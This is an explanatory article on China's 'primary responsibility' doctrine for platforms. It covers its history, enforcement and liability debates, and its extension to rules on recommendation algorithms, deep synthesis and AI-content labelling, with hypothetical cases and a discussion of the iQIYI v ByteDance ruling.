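# Primary responsibility (主体责任) in China's AI regulation

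## What primary responsibility means and where it came from

Primary responsibility (主体责任, *zhuti zeren*) is a duty that Chinese internet regulation places on the organisation running an online service. The organisation must prevent, find and correct problems on the service, and answer to regulators if it does not. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content across the country. The duty developed in rules for websites and social media. From 2022 the CAC included it in rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the use of AI to make or alter images, sound and other media) and generative AI.

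Suppose a user of a microblogging site posts an invented report that a dam has collapsed, and the post spreads. The user has broken the rules against rumours that disturb public order and may face a penalty. The site must take the post down, keep a record of it, act against the account and report the matter. If the site leaves the post up, the CAC can summon the company's executives, fine the company or suspend part of the service, even though nobody at the company wrote the post.

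Producer responsibility (网络信息内容生产者责任) is a separate term for the responsibility of whoever makes the content, as distinct from whoever hosts it. The two roles are easy to distinguish on a microblog, but much harder to distinguish when the service itself generates the text.

### The term and its translations

主体 can mean the main part of something or, in legal Chinese, the subject or entity that holds rights and duties. Translators have used both senses. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "main responsibility" in *China's cyberspace watchdog steps up regulation on online platform operators* (2021). Mok's *Guidelines for Implementing Entity Responsibilities of Internet Platforms* (2021) uses the legal sense. *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), translated by the Stanford-hosted project DigiChina, uses both "main responsibilities"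 and "primary responsibility" for the same Chinese phrase within a single paragraph.

"Entity" shows that the duty falls on an organisation. "Primary" is closer to how the CAC has explained the idea, since in 2021 it described platforms as the "first responsible person" (第一责任人) for managing content. No translation should suggest that the platform alone is responsible, because the content's author and the officials who supervise the platform are also answerable.

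### From the 2000 rules to the 2019 provisions

The oldest rules behind primary responsibility are in a decree that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 25 September 2000, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). Article 16 applied only when a provider found obviously banned information on its site. The provider then had to stop transmitting it at once, keep the records and report to the authorities. Other articles imposed broader duties. In China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, another English version of the decree, Article 13 requires providers to ensure that the information they supply is lawful, and Article 14 requires news, publishing and bulletin-board services to log what they carry and when.

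The phrase "primary responsibility" became prominent from about 2014, as platforms replaced news sites as the main route to information. Xi (2016), in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, gave it the form that officials have repeated since: internet companies bear primary responsibility, government regulators strengthen their supervision, and the two cooperate closely. Under this model, the state adds a layer of control inside each company and supervises that layer, rather than handing supervision over to companies. Every relevant regulation on platform responsibility since 2017 has included the phrase.

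The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, gave the duty a firmer basis in law. Article 49 of the current text requires network operators to "strengthen the management of information published by their users", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Operators that discover banned information must stop it, delete it, prevent its spread, keep records and report it.

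The CAC then wrote the phrase into a general rule on content, its provisions on the governance of the online information "ecology", which are dated 15 December 2019 and have been in force since 1 March 2020. Article 8 requires platforms to fulfil primary responsibility for managing information content, strengthen governance of their own "ecology", and cultivate a positive and healthy online culture. Hebei University of Technology's *网络文明专题学习参考资料汇编* (2022), a collection of study materials on online conduct, reproduces the provisions in full.

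The surrounding articles spell out this responsibility by sorting information into three classes. Platforms may not spread illegal information, which includes subversion, pornography and defamation. They must "prevent and resist" harmful information, such as sensational headlines, celebrity scandal and vulgarity. The provisions also encourage them to put approved material, including publicity for Party policy, in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. Under Article 12, a platform that uses personalised recommendation must build its model around these classes and provide for human intervention and user choice. This requirement came two years before the CAC's dedicated rules on recommendation algorithms.

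In 2000, a provider mostly had to react to prohibited content it found. By 2020, it had to organise itself to find such content, and it had some responsibility for what users saw first.

### The documents of autumn 2021

On 15 September 2021 the CAC published opinions devoted entirely to primary responsibility for content. They contain no penalties of their own, but they are the fullest official account of what the duty involves. They set platforms ten tasks:

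1. Understand the duty, which includes answering for the results of how content appears.
2. Write community rules, with lists of illegal and harmful content, and apply them without favouritism.
3. Verify, grade and monitor accounts, and stop banned users from returning under new names.
4. Review content under an editor-in-chief, with more human reviewers and repeated checks on sensitive subjects.
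5. Raise quality by funding and promoting good material and carrying more from mainstream media.
6. Control how information spreads, from the sourcing of news to the choice of trending topics.
7. Manage influential functions: rankings, recommendation algorithms, pop-ups, search results and chat groups.
8. Operate lawfully, which includes a security assessment (a review of risks) before launching new technology able to mobilise public opinion.
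9. Protect minors, with better anti-addiction systems and youth modes.
10. Employ and train enough staff, and keep a blacklist of offenders in the trade.

The CAC also told companies to treat the work as a "CEO project" and to report on it to their local CAC office each year.

Press accounts of this document differed a good deal. Xinhua stressed a clean cyberspace, real-name registration and the protection of children. *China's cyberspace watchdog presses Internet platforms to vet their online content* (Ye, 2021) reported an order to step up self-censorship and the censorship of users. The text supports both readings, since the task on protecting minors is detailed and the guiding principles apply political standards to every stage of internet management. Chinascope's *China Stepped up Control of Web Contents* focused on the political aim, quoting the demand that platforms keep to "the correct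 political direction".

Two days later nine agencies, among them the CAC, the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, signed the guiding opinions on algorithms. The most important sentence for AI regulation is that enterprises should "take primary responsibility for the outcomes produced in applying algorithms" (DigiChina's translation). Until then the duty had concerned items of content, which a reviewer can check one by one. An algorithm's outcomes include patterns that can't be seen in any single item, such as unfair treatment of some users or the steady promotion of one kind of story. The agencies gave themselves about three years to build a system of risk monitoring, assessment and algorithm filing (registering an algorithm and information about it with the CAC). The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms turned much of this into binding rules.

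Another regulator then adopted the term. On 29 October 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer matters, published draft guidelines on platforms' primary responsibility. According to Mok, they set requirements for "mega platforms" in nine areas, including fair competition, data management, risk assessment and security audits. The guidelines were still a draft for comment when Mok wrote that November and had no legal force, but they applied the term to much more than banned posts.

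Content regulators have also kept using the term. In July 2023 the CAC issued 13 requirements for "self-media" (independent accounts without state affiliation). Platforms bear primary responsibility for checking these accounts' qualifications and dealing with violations, according to Caixin's *China Strengthens Rules for Self-Media With Onus on Platforms to Vet* (2023). Four agencies used the term again in cyberbullying rules that took effect in August 2024 (Caixin, *China Rolls Out New Rules for Online Sites to Curb Cyberbullying*, 2024).

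### What platforms have to do

In day-to-day terms the duty comes down to a handful of systems that every large platform runs:

- **An editor-in-chief.** Any service with a news licence, which in principle covers the big social platforms, must have one person who takes ultimate responsibility for content, as a newspaper does.
- **Real-name registration.** Users may display a nickname, but they must verify their identity, usually through a mobile number or identity card, before they can post.
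- **Real-time monitoring.** Platforms must patrol their own services continuously. European law, by contrast, does not impose a general duty to monitor.
- **Record keeping.** Services keep user records for at least 60 days, and microblogs for six months.
- **Grading of accounts.** Platforms score accounts by their conduct and sort them by size and subject. A large account that writes about politics gets closer attention than a small one about cooking, and serious offenders go on a blacklist.

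Platforms must also display a link to the CAC's public reporting site, and the 2019 provisions add an annual report on content governance.

Companies grade accounts to keep the rest of the work manageable. Reviewers cannot read everything, so platforms concentrate on the accounts most likely to cause trouble with the regulator.

### How regulators enforce it

Most enforcement is administrative, and much of it is informal. The usual first step is a summons (约谈), a meeting where officials list a platform's failings to its executives and require it to correct them. Under the 2019 provisions, CAC offices at city level and above can summon a platform, warn it and set a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop updating content. Regulators can also have an app removed from app stores, usually temporarily, or shut down a service.

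Campaigns, by contrast, begin with a theme and apply it to everyone. A November 2018 campaign against disorder among individually run public accounts suspended or closed 9,800 accounts. On 1 January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began a one-month drive against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas and cartoons. It told video platforms to fulfil their primary responsibility by tightening review and removing offending videos, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

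In more serious cases, regulators often fine a platform as well as summoning it. Between January and November 2021 they fined Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan (about $2.2 million). The average fine was 325,000 yuan, a small sum for a company of Weibo's size. The frequency of the fines probably mattered more than the money, because it gave officials an occasion to press their demands almost once a week. Platforms can legally challenge such decisions in court but seldom do, which is unsurprising when the same authorities can withdraw their licences.

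The maximum fine has since risen steeply. DLA Piper's *China* (2025) describes the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law as the first since its enactment in 2016 and mainly concerned with enforcement. Before they took effect on 1 January 2026, the highest fine for failing to stop banned content was 500,000 yuan. Article 69 of the amended law, in CSET's translation, sets three levels of fines.

| Circumstances | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on each responsible individual (yuan) |
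|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure to stop, delete, record or report | 50,000–500,000, at the regulator's discretion | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

The old maximum is now the top of the lowest band. At the middle level the regulator may also order a suspension, a closure or the loss of a licence, and at the highest level it must. For a large Chinese platform, suspension remains a heavier threat than a fine. The fines in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) are separate and concern failures of network security, such as large data leaks. Even 10 million yuan is modest compared with the fines allowed under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which can reach 6 percent of a platform's worldwide revenue.

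Criminal law also backs these duties, though prosecutors rarely use it against platform executives. In 2016 a court sentenced the chief executive of Kuaibo, a video service that carried tens of thousands of pornographic videos, to 42 months in prison. A provider can also commit the offence of refusing to perform network security duties. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation reprinted by Hebei University of Technology, this can happen when the provider refuses a regulator's written order to make corrections and illegal material then spreads widely. The spread of 200 illegal videos meets the last condition.

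### Whether this is strict liability

Rebecca MacKinnon and co-authors sorted national systems into three models of platform liability. The United States gives platforms broad immunity for what users post. The European Union makes immunity conditional on removing illegal content once the platform knows of it. They classify China as a strict liability system, in which platforms are liable for unlawful content whether or not they were at fault.

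The researcher Jufang Wang objects that this label can mislead because it conflates two kinds of liability. A platform may be strictly liable to the government for some kinds of banned content, especially politically sensitive material. But the Civil Code governs its liability to people injured by posts, and China's approach there is much more like Europe's.

Suppose a post defames a shopkeeper. Under the Code's notice-and-takedown rule, the shopkeeper can notify the platform, giving preliminary evidence and a real name. The platform must pass the notice to the user who wrote the post and promptly take suitable measures, such as deleting or blocking it. If it fails to act in time, it becomes jointly liable with the user, but only for the additional harm caused by the delay. A shopkeeper who sends a mistaken notice is liable for the damage it causes. Under the red-flag rule, a platform that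 knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable even without a notice. Both rules base liability on fault, so a platform is liable only if it ignored something it should have acted on, not merely because the post caused harm.

Wang is right about civil liability. Article 75 of the Cybersecurity Law provides that anyone who causes harm by violating it bears civil liability "in accordance with law". The ordinary civil rules therefore govern the shopkeeper's claim for damages, whether or not the CAC imposes a fine.

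Even on the regulatory side, "strict" may not fit. The duty to delete in Article 49 begins when the operator discovers banned information, so on paper some knowledge still matters. The 2019 provisions, however, forbid platforms to spread illegal information and do not mention knowledge, and the 2021 opinions hold platforms responsible for results. A platform that failed to notice a post could argue that it had discovered nothing. But it also had a duty to look for such posts, and companies are so reluctant to go to court that the argument is rarely tested. In practice, the standard seems closer to strict liability than the statute's wording suggests.

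### Vague duties and the official case

Critics object that duties this broad make companies responsible for censorship and push them to delete too much. The 2019 provisions define harmful information vaguely, including "inappropriate" comment on disasters, vulgar content and anything else with a bad effect on the online ecology. When the CAC published them, the Japanese news agency Kyodo warned that a wide range of content might become punishable depending on how the Party and government interpreted them. *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定*, Yamamoto's commentary on the provisions, quotes that report but adds that people in Japan also complain about abuses of online freedom and call for regulation. The difference, according to Yamamoto, is that individuals judge what is harmful in Japan, while the Party and government do so in China.

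Primary responsibility may lead platforms to delete lawful posts when the rules are unclear, because deleting one risks only annoying a user, while leaving up a post the regulator dislikes risks a summons, a fine or a suspension. The 2023 self-media requirements add to this concern. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they call for prompt action against accounts that weigh in on "hot-button topics" with a potentially harmful impact, a category that could include much ordinary comment.

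This is a persuasive prediction about behaviour, but it does not show how many lawful posts disappear. Platforms also make money from lively discussion, and Weibo and WeChat often leave up posts that challenge official accounts, at least for a while. On paper, the rules limit deletion too. The 2019 provisions forbid platforms to delete information in order to harm others' lawful rights or make illegal gains, and under the 2021 opinions, they should not go beyond the scope of their own community rules. These limits look weak compared with the penalties for leaving posts up.

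The CAC made the official case in the preamble to the 2021 opinions. It argued that platforms have become an important channel for producing and spreading information, have both a social and a public character, and are irreplaceable in keeping content safe and protecting users' rights. It partly blamed the persistence of illegal and harmful material on platforms that misunderstood their role, lacked proper systems or managed them badly. The case also has a practical basis that does not depend on Chinese politics, because the company that designs a service and holds its data can usually find a problem before a regulator can.

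Chen and Xu offer a more independent defence in *State, Society, and Market*. They argue that foreign scholars attribute too much of Chinese AI governance to the state's wish to survive, and that social and commercial demands also shape the rules. Their best evidence is the system that limits children's time on games and video apps. Many parents wanted it, and ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, extended it with its own youth mode. This is a good reason not to treat every part of primary responsibility as censorship, but it is weaker evidence against the critics on political speech, where the categories are widest and a platform risks the most by leaving a post up.

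## Recommendation algorithms: the 2022 provisions

The guiding opinions of September 2021 made companies responsible for what their algorithms produce. Binding duties followed on 1 March 2022, when the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions took effect. The CAC issued the Provisions jointly with the market regulator and the ministries in charge of telecoms and the police.

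The provisions reach well beyond what most people would call recommendation. Article 2 covers online services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users, and it names five types:

1. Generation and synthesis, such as a tool that writes text or swaps faces.
2. Personalised push, such as a feed of videos chosen for one viewer.
3. Ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics.
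4. Search and filtering.
5. Dispatch and decision-making, such as the system that assigns a meal delivery to a rider.

The duties fall on whoever offers the service, so the rule does not cover a company that only writes a ranking model for someone else. Liu Tianlong (2025), a master's student in law, defends this choice in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, arguing that an algorithm affects people only once a service uses it. Liu is also one of the rule's more detailed critics.

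### Primary responsibility for algorithm security

Article 7 requires providers to fulfil their 算法安全主体责任, or primary responsibility for algorithm security. In the official Chinese text, a list of eight internal systems follows the phrase. Article 7 does not define these systems, but other articles partly specify most of them.

| System that Article 7 requires | Related duties elsewhere in the provisions |
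|---|---|
| Review of how the algorithm works | Regular checks of models, data and outcomes (Article 8) |
| Ethics review | No models that lead users into addiction or overspending (Article 8) |
| User registration | No use of algorithms to register fake accounts (Article 14) |
| Content review | A database of features for recognising illegal and harmful material (Article 9) |
| Data security and personal information protection | Limits on user tags, and a way for users to delete them (Articles 10 and 17) |
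| Action against telecom and online fraud | Monitoring for fraud in services for older people (Article 19) |
| Security assessment and monitoring | Assessments by the provider and by regulators (Articles 27 and 28) |
| Response to security incidents | None |

The provider must also publish the rules of its recommendation service and employ specialist staff in proportion to the service's size.

Extending the duty to the ranking system makes the company responsible even for how it recommends lawful posts. Suppose a fourteen-year-old lingers on videos about dieting, and the ranking model then shows her two hundred of them in a week. Each video might pass review on its own, but Article 8 requires the provider to check the outcomes of its models, and Article 18 forbids it to push material that could lead minors into harmful habits. The provider cannot blame a user for a selection that no user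 made. Su Hua, a co-founder of the short-video company Kuaishou, had already accepted something similar. According to 中国电子报 (2022), an electronics-industry newspaper, Su said publicly that a community's algorithms have values because there are people behind them.

The wider duty also covers how platforms treat workers and customers as part of their primary responsibility. Under Article 20, platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, including through the algorithms that allocate orders. Article 21 forbids platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

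Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in *Translation* that an earlier draft of the provisions barred "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final Article 10 bars only tags based on illegal or harmful keywords.

### A short-video feed under the rule

Article 6 requires a company running a short-video app in China to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content in line with approved social and political values. Article 11 applies this to the places where most people look: the first screen, trending searches, featured items, rankings and pop-ups. The company must also give staff a way to intervene by hand, so it cannot rely solely on a model that maximises viewing time.

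If the company finds that a user has uploaded an unlabeled video generated by an algorithm, it must add a label before the video spreads further. If the video is illegal, the usual duties to remove and report it apply. Article 10 adds a duty specific to ranking. The company may not record illegal or harmful keywords as a viewer's interests, so it cannot tag someone who watched three gambling clips as a gambling fan and recommend a fourth on that basis.

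The company must also tell viewers clearly that it uses a recommendation algorithm, and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must offer either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and it must stop recommending as soon as a viewer turns them off. Because the company can choose which to offer, a viewer may end up with a feed ranked by general popularity, which Article 11 still governs.

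The company must file its algorithm if the service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability, a phrase the provisions do not define. A separate CAC rule on security assessments, which Liu quotes, lists forums, chat groups, livestreaming and short video among its examples. It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people for a particular activity. This definition sets no minimum number of users, so the app meets it from launch.

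The company must therefore carry out a security assessment under Article 27. Regulators can also assess the service themselves and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find. The company must keep logs and supply data and technical help for these inspections, and the inspectors must keep its trade secrets confidential.

Algorithm filing is a separate step, due within ten working days after the service starts. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to process the filing. If the file is complete, the office accepts it, issues a number and publishes the entry. Otherwise, it refuses the filing and gives reasons. The company must display the number prominently in the app, link to the public entry, and report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

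### What a filing contains and what it means in law

The file includes the company's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to publish. Liu adds that the file names the person responsible for algorithm security and describes how the company carries out that responsibility.

The public sees only a small part of each filing, which gives the type of algorithm, the company, the filing number and a summary of how the algorithm works. The CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, including entries from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that the public part was usually a single page.

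The register has since grown a great deal. By Liu's count, companies had filed 940 deep synthesis algorithms alone by April 2024. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC reports 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, but this figure counts generative AI services, which go through a separate filing from the algorithms in this register, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

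Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing, and Liu sorts them into four groups. Some see it as a de facto licence, since an unfiled algorithm cannot lawfully be on the market. Others see it as an official confirmation, which shows users that the state has recognised the algorithm. A third group holds that the company merely notifies the regulator, so an accepted filing neither approves the algorithm nor shifts any of its risk to the state. Liu prefers to call filing a "factual act", which gathers information for later supervision and does not itself change anyone's rights.

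The wording of the provisions suggests that filing is not a licence. The deadline runs from the start of the service, so a company can file after launch, and officials must accept any complete file. The difference would matter if a filed algorithm caused harm, because a company with a licence could argue that the state had approved what it was doing. Liu's article denies that filing is a licence but later recommends strict review and firm approval in advance, which would make it one.

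Liu's criticism of the scope is harder to answer. The five types cover shopping, news and entertainment, and the trigger for filing depends on a definition in another rule. The second half of that definition is so broad that a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether it covers a shopping app with customer reviews. The required contents do not vary with risk, although Article 23 provides for grading providers by factors such as audience size and the importance of their data. Companies also decide much of what they disclose to the public. Liu proposes tying both filing and disclosure to risk and listing the secrets that companies need not reveal.

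The case for filing rests on "agile governance", which Liu traces to a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper. It holds that regulators who cannot predict where a technology is going should supervise it continuously and revise their rules as they learn. Filing fits this approach because a company can launch first and report soon afterwards, and the difficulties it meets can show officials what to correct. This is a reasonable defence of an early, light procedure, and even of some vagueness in its terms. But it depends on officials learning from the files, and Liu describes their review as a check of form. It also does little to justify the thin public entries, since outsiders can't give much useful feedback on a one-page summary.

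### Penalties and campaigns

Article 31 sets the penalties for breaching Article 7 and several other duties, including those on model checks, user tags, opt-outs and filing. Regulators first give a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan and order it to suspend updates. These penalties apply only where no law or administrative regulation already sets one.

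For other breaches, such as leaving up illegal content or skipping the security assessment, Article 32 refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which sets much larger fines for content violations. The newest duties, which concern the ranking system, therefore tend to carry the smallest fines.

Much of the visible enforcement has come through campaigns. The four agencies behind the provisions ran one against algorithm problems from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao lists the campaign's targets in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*: feeds so uniform that they enclose users in "information cocoons", manipulated rankings, harm to gig workers, higher prices for regular customers, and a general failure to use algorithms for users' good. Companies had to inspect themselves against an official checklist. For feeds, the checklist covered how users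 choose their interests, how companies manage tags, and whether measures against addiction work.

In Shanghai, such a campaign reached the data that delivery apps use to estimate trip times. People had complained that riders who broke traffic rules were causing the apps to expect ever faster trips. According to 上海市市场监管局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply from the city's market regulator to a local legislator, officials guided platforms to replace the fixed delivery time with a window. The platforms also removed orders with implausibly short times or traffic violations from the data behind their estimates. Content review would not have found this problem. A year later, in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), the same regulator described platforms' primary responsibility as its means of improving dispatch and pay algorithms.

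The 2026 campaign focused on "lifestyle" platforms, which sell services such as meal delivery, rides and travel. In January the authorities issued a trial "negative list" for their algorithms. The CAC then pressed 19 platforms to address the listed problems, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). In early May the CAC announced that 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments, as reported in TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan, a delivery company, published 13 measures on issues such as order allocation and overtime. Qunar, a travel site, set up a task force on price discrimination and other issues. Issuing a trial list and then working through it with companies looks more like agile governance than filing does.

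The Communist Party's Social Work Department also expanded its work on platform algorithms, from 8 companies in 2025 to 25 in 2026, Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported. By 10 November 2026, 18 platforms had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers on algorithms and working conditions, according to 今晚在线's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026). Meituan and Taobao's delivery service ended fines for lateness, and the freight platform Huolala promised to lower its overall commission to about 9 percent.

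The totals mostly measure what companies did or promised. The 63 changes followed self-inspections, and counting them gives a new feedback form the same weight as a rebuilt dispatch system. To show that users or workers benefited, researchers would need before-and-after figures on accidents per delivery, hourly pay or the prices that regular customers see. The end of lateness fines is better evidence than any total because riders can check it, though a platform could still recover the money by paying riders lower rates.

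### iQIYI v ByteDance

In what Chinese commentators called the country's first algorithm recommendation case, a Beijing court considered a platform's liability to someone injured by its recommendations. The court ruled on 21 December 2021, before the provisions took effect, and applied the ordinary civil rules on fault.

The streaming company iQIYI held exclusive online rights to the hit drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. Users of Toutiao, a ByteDance app, uploaded short clips of the show, and Toutiao's feed recommended the clips to a large audience. ByteDance argued that it only stored users' files and had taken reasonable care. A Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains why the Haidian District court disagreed.

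The court first considered whether ByteDance knew about the infringement. iQIYI's warning letters had not identified the infringing files precisely, because they gave no addresses for particular clips. But the drama was famous, the clips were popular, and ByteDance's own system was recommending them, so the company had the means and good reason to know about the infringement.

The court found that infringing clips kept appearing in large numbers after the date ByteDance gave for introducing copyright controls, and that the company was slow to deal with them. Even if the algorithm couldn't recognise a clip's content, ByteDance could decide which videos were eligible for recommendation, adjust how the system chose among them, and send clips already circulating back for review. Because it recommended videos as well as storing them, it owed a higher duty of care. The court ordered it to pay 1.5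 million yuan in damages and 500,000 yuan in costs.

The ruling against ByteDance applies the red-flag rule to a ranking system, and liability still depends on fault. ByteDance lost because it should have known about the infringement and did too little, and iQIYI did not have to show that ByteDance had broken any CAC rule. Like Article 7, the court's reasoning starts from the company's control over what the feed promotes.

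It remains unclear how much care platforms must take. Li Hongjiang and Qiao Yuda of Guantao write in *论"算法推荐"视阈下的互联网平台注意义务* that they expect considerable uncertainty because judges have discretion over the key factors. The commentary that CSIS translated also warns against excessive caution. Some of the clips used only fragments of the show and were probably lawful, and a platform that stopped recommending everything doubtful would make those hard to find too. This over-compliance is harder to detect than deletion because an uploader may never learn that the feed has stopped showing a video.

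## Deep synthesis: the 2022 provisions and the labelling rules

The rule on recommendation algorithms lists generation and synthesis among its five types of algorithm but sets few duties specific to them. The CAC added more in the Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions, which it issued with the ministries for industry and public security on 25 November 2022. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

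Article 23 defines deep synthesis as technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include face swapping, voice cloning, music generation, photo restoration and question-and-answer dialogue. Because the list includes dialogue, the provisions already covered chatbots when the agencies signed them, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agencies did not publish the text until December.

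### Primary responsibility for information security

Article 7 requires the service provider to fulfil its 信息安全主体责任, or primary responsibility for information security. In Chinese internet regulation, "information security" covers the lawfulness of content as well as the safety of data.

Article 7 then lists almost the same internal systems as the rules for recommendation algorithms, but leaves out security assessment, which later articles cover separately. It also replaces the requirement to employ specialist staff in proportion to the service's size with a requirement for "secure and controllable" technical safeguards.

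The larger change is that the provider must step in before the user has published anything, whereas review on a microblog begins with a post. Article 10 requires the provider to review, by machine or by hand, both what users put into the service and what comes out. A company that runs an image generator therefore has to check the prompt and any uploaded photograph as well as the finished picture. If the provider finds that someone has used its service to spread false information, Article 11 requires it to refute the falsehood, keep records and report to the authorities.

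### Who owes what

Unlike the recommendation rule, the deep synthesis provisions also cover technical supporters (技术支持者), companies that only supply the technology behind someone else's service. The provisions also impose duties on users and app stores.

| Role | Example | Main duties under the 2022 provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The operator of a face-swap app | Verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs, add marks, keep logs, handle complaints, report violations |
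| Technical supporter | The developer of the model behind the app | Secure the training data, check the algorithm regularly, assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, file the algorithm |
| User | Someone who makes or spreads a clip with the app | Make no illegal content or fake news, leave the marks in place, get consent from anyone whose face or voice the clip alters |
| App store | The store that lists the app | Check the app's security assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules |

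The provider and the technical supporter share some duties, including those on training data and security assessment. Article 8 also requires the provider to remind supporters and users of their obligations, but doing so does not relieve the provider of its own. The provisions make the provider alone responsible for identity checks, content review, logs and reports to regulators. It can outsource some of the work, and Article 15 expressly allows it to commission a professional body for the security assessment. But if a review fails, the CAC would still summon the provider's executives, regardless of any contract with the model's developer.

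The provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers regulators to other laws, so they can impose fines under the Cybersecurity Law. Article 21 also lets regulators make a provider or technical supporter suspend updates, new registrations or other services if they find a serious information security risk.

### Hidden marks and visible labels

Article 16 requires the provider to mark everything that users generate or edit with its service, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. This applies to chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates content or significantly changes it. For other services, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.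 A tool that removes scratches from an old family photograph would probably have to add the Article 16 mark but could leave the visible label to the user.

The CAC and three other agencies turned these two articles into detailed instructions in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, dated 7 March 2025. The measures have been in force since 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, on how to make the labels.

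The visible label is text, sound or a graphic that users can plainly perceive. On a video, it must appear in the opening frame and around the player. The standard requires lettering at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shorter side, and the opening label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. A chatbot's label can appear in the interface. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI app for travel tips and notices a new line telling him to verify the answer.

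The hidden mark goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in its header. The mark labels the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. It does not have to name the user, but an investigator can use it to identify the provider, which keeps logs and has verified its users' identities.

Some users have good reasons to want an image without a visible label, such as a film-maker who needs a synthetic background. Article 9 of the measures lets the provider supply a file without one if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The provider must still add the hidden mark.

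### Platforms that only distribute content

A clip made in one app often finds its audience on another. Before September 2025 the second company had to label synthetic content that it found, under the recommendation rule, but had no specific duty to look for marks. Article 6 of the labelling measures now requires services that distribute online content to check the metadata of files for a hidden mark. The next step depends on the result:

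1. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must tell viewers that it is.
2. If there is no hidden mark but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform must tell viewers that it may be.
3. If there is no hidden mark and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is synthetic.

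In each case the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata, so the next platform to receive the file can find a mark even if the original mark is gone. Platforms must also let uploaders declare synthetic content and remind them to do so. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and, if it does, check its labelling documents.

The measures give no instructions for files that show none of these signs. They also set no accuracy standard for detection, so it is unclear how thoroughly a platform must check.

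### A face-swap clip from app to platform

A hypothetical case shows how the duties relate to one another. Lin uses a face-swap app to put a well-known doctor's face on an actor selling joint pills. The app runs on another company's model.

Before Lin starts, the app's operator and the model's developer must both have assessed the security of the face-swapping tool, and the app store must have checked the app's assessment and filing. The operator must verify Lin's identity and tell Lin to inform the doctor and obtain the doctor's separate consent, which Lin does not do. The operator must then review the photograph Lin uploads and the finished clip. If it approves the clip, it must add the hidden mark and the visible label and keep a log.

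Lin crops out the label and records the clip from a screen, which creates a new file without the original metadata. This breaks the bans on removing marks in both the 2022 provisions and the 2025 measures. The measures also forbid supplying tools or services for malicious removal. The app has met its labelling duty, though regulators might still ask why its review approved a clip of a famous doctor advertising pills.

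Lin now posts the clip on a video platform without the required declaration. The platform checks the metadata and finds nothing. If its software detects a remnant of the label or an unnatural edge along the jaw, the platform must mark the clip as suspected synthetic content and add its own details to the metadata. Otherwise, the clip appears without a label, and the platform has probably not yet broken the labelling measures.

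Once the doctor complains, the platform must remove the clip, keep a record and report it, because a fake endorsement of this kind is unlawful even if it is labelled. The doctor's claim for damages is a separate civil matter.

If Lin had cropped the picture and done nothing else, the hidden mark might have survived, and the platform would have had to label the clip outright as synthetic.

### Sanctions and campaigns

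The CAC penalised apps first, announcing warnings, correction orders and app-store removals on 25 November 2025 for those that had failed to follow the labelling measures (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*). By mid-February 2026 the authorities had also penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026).

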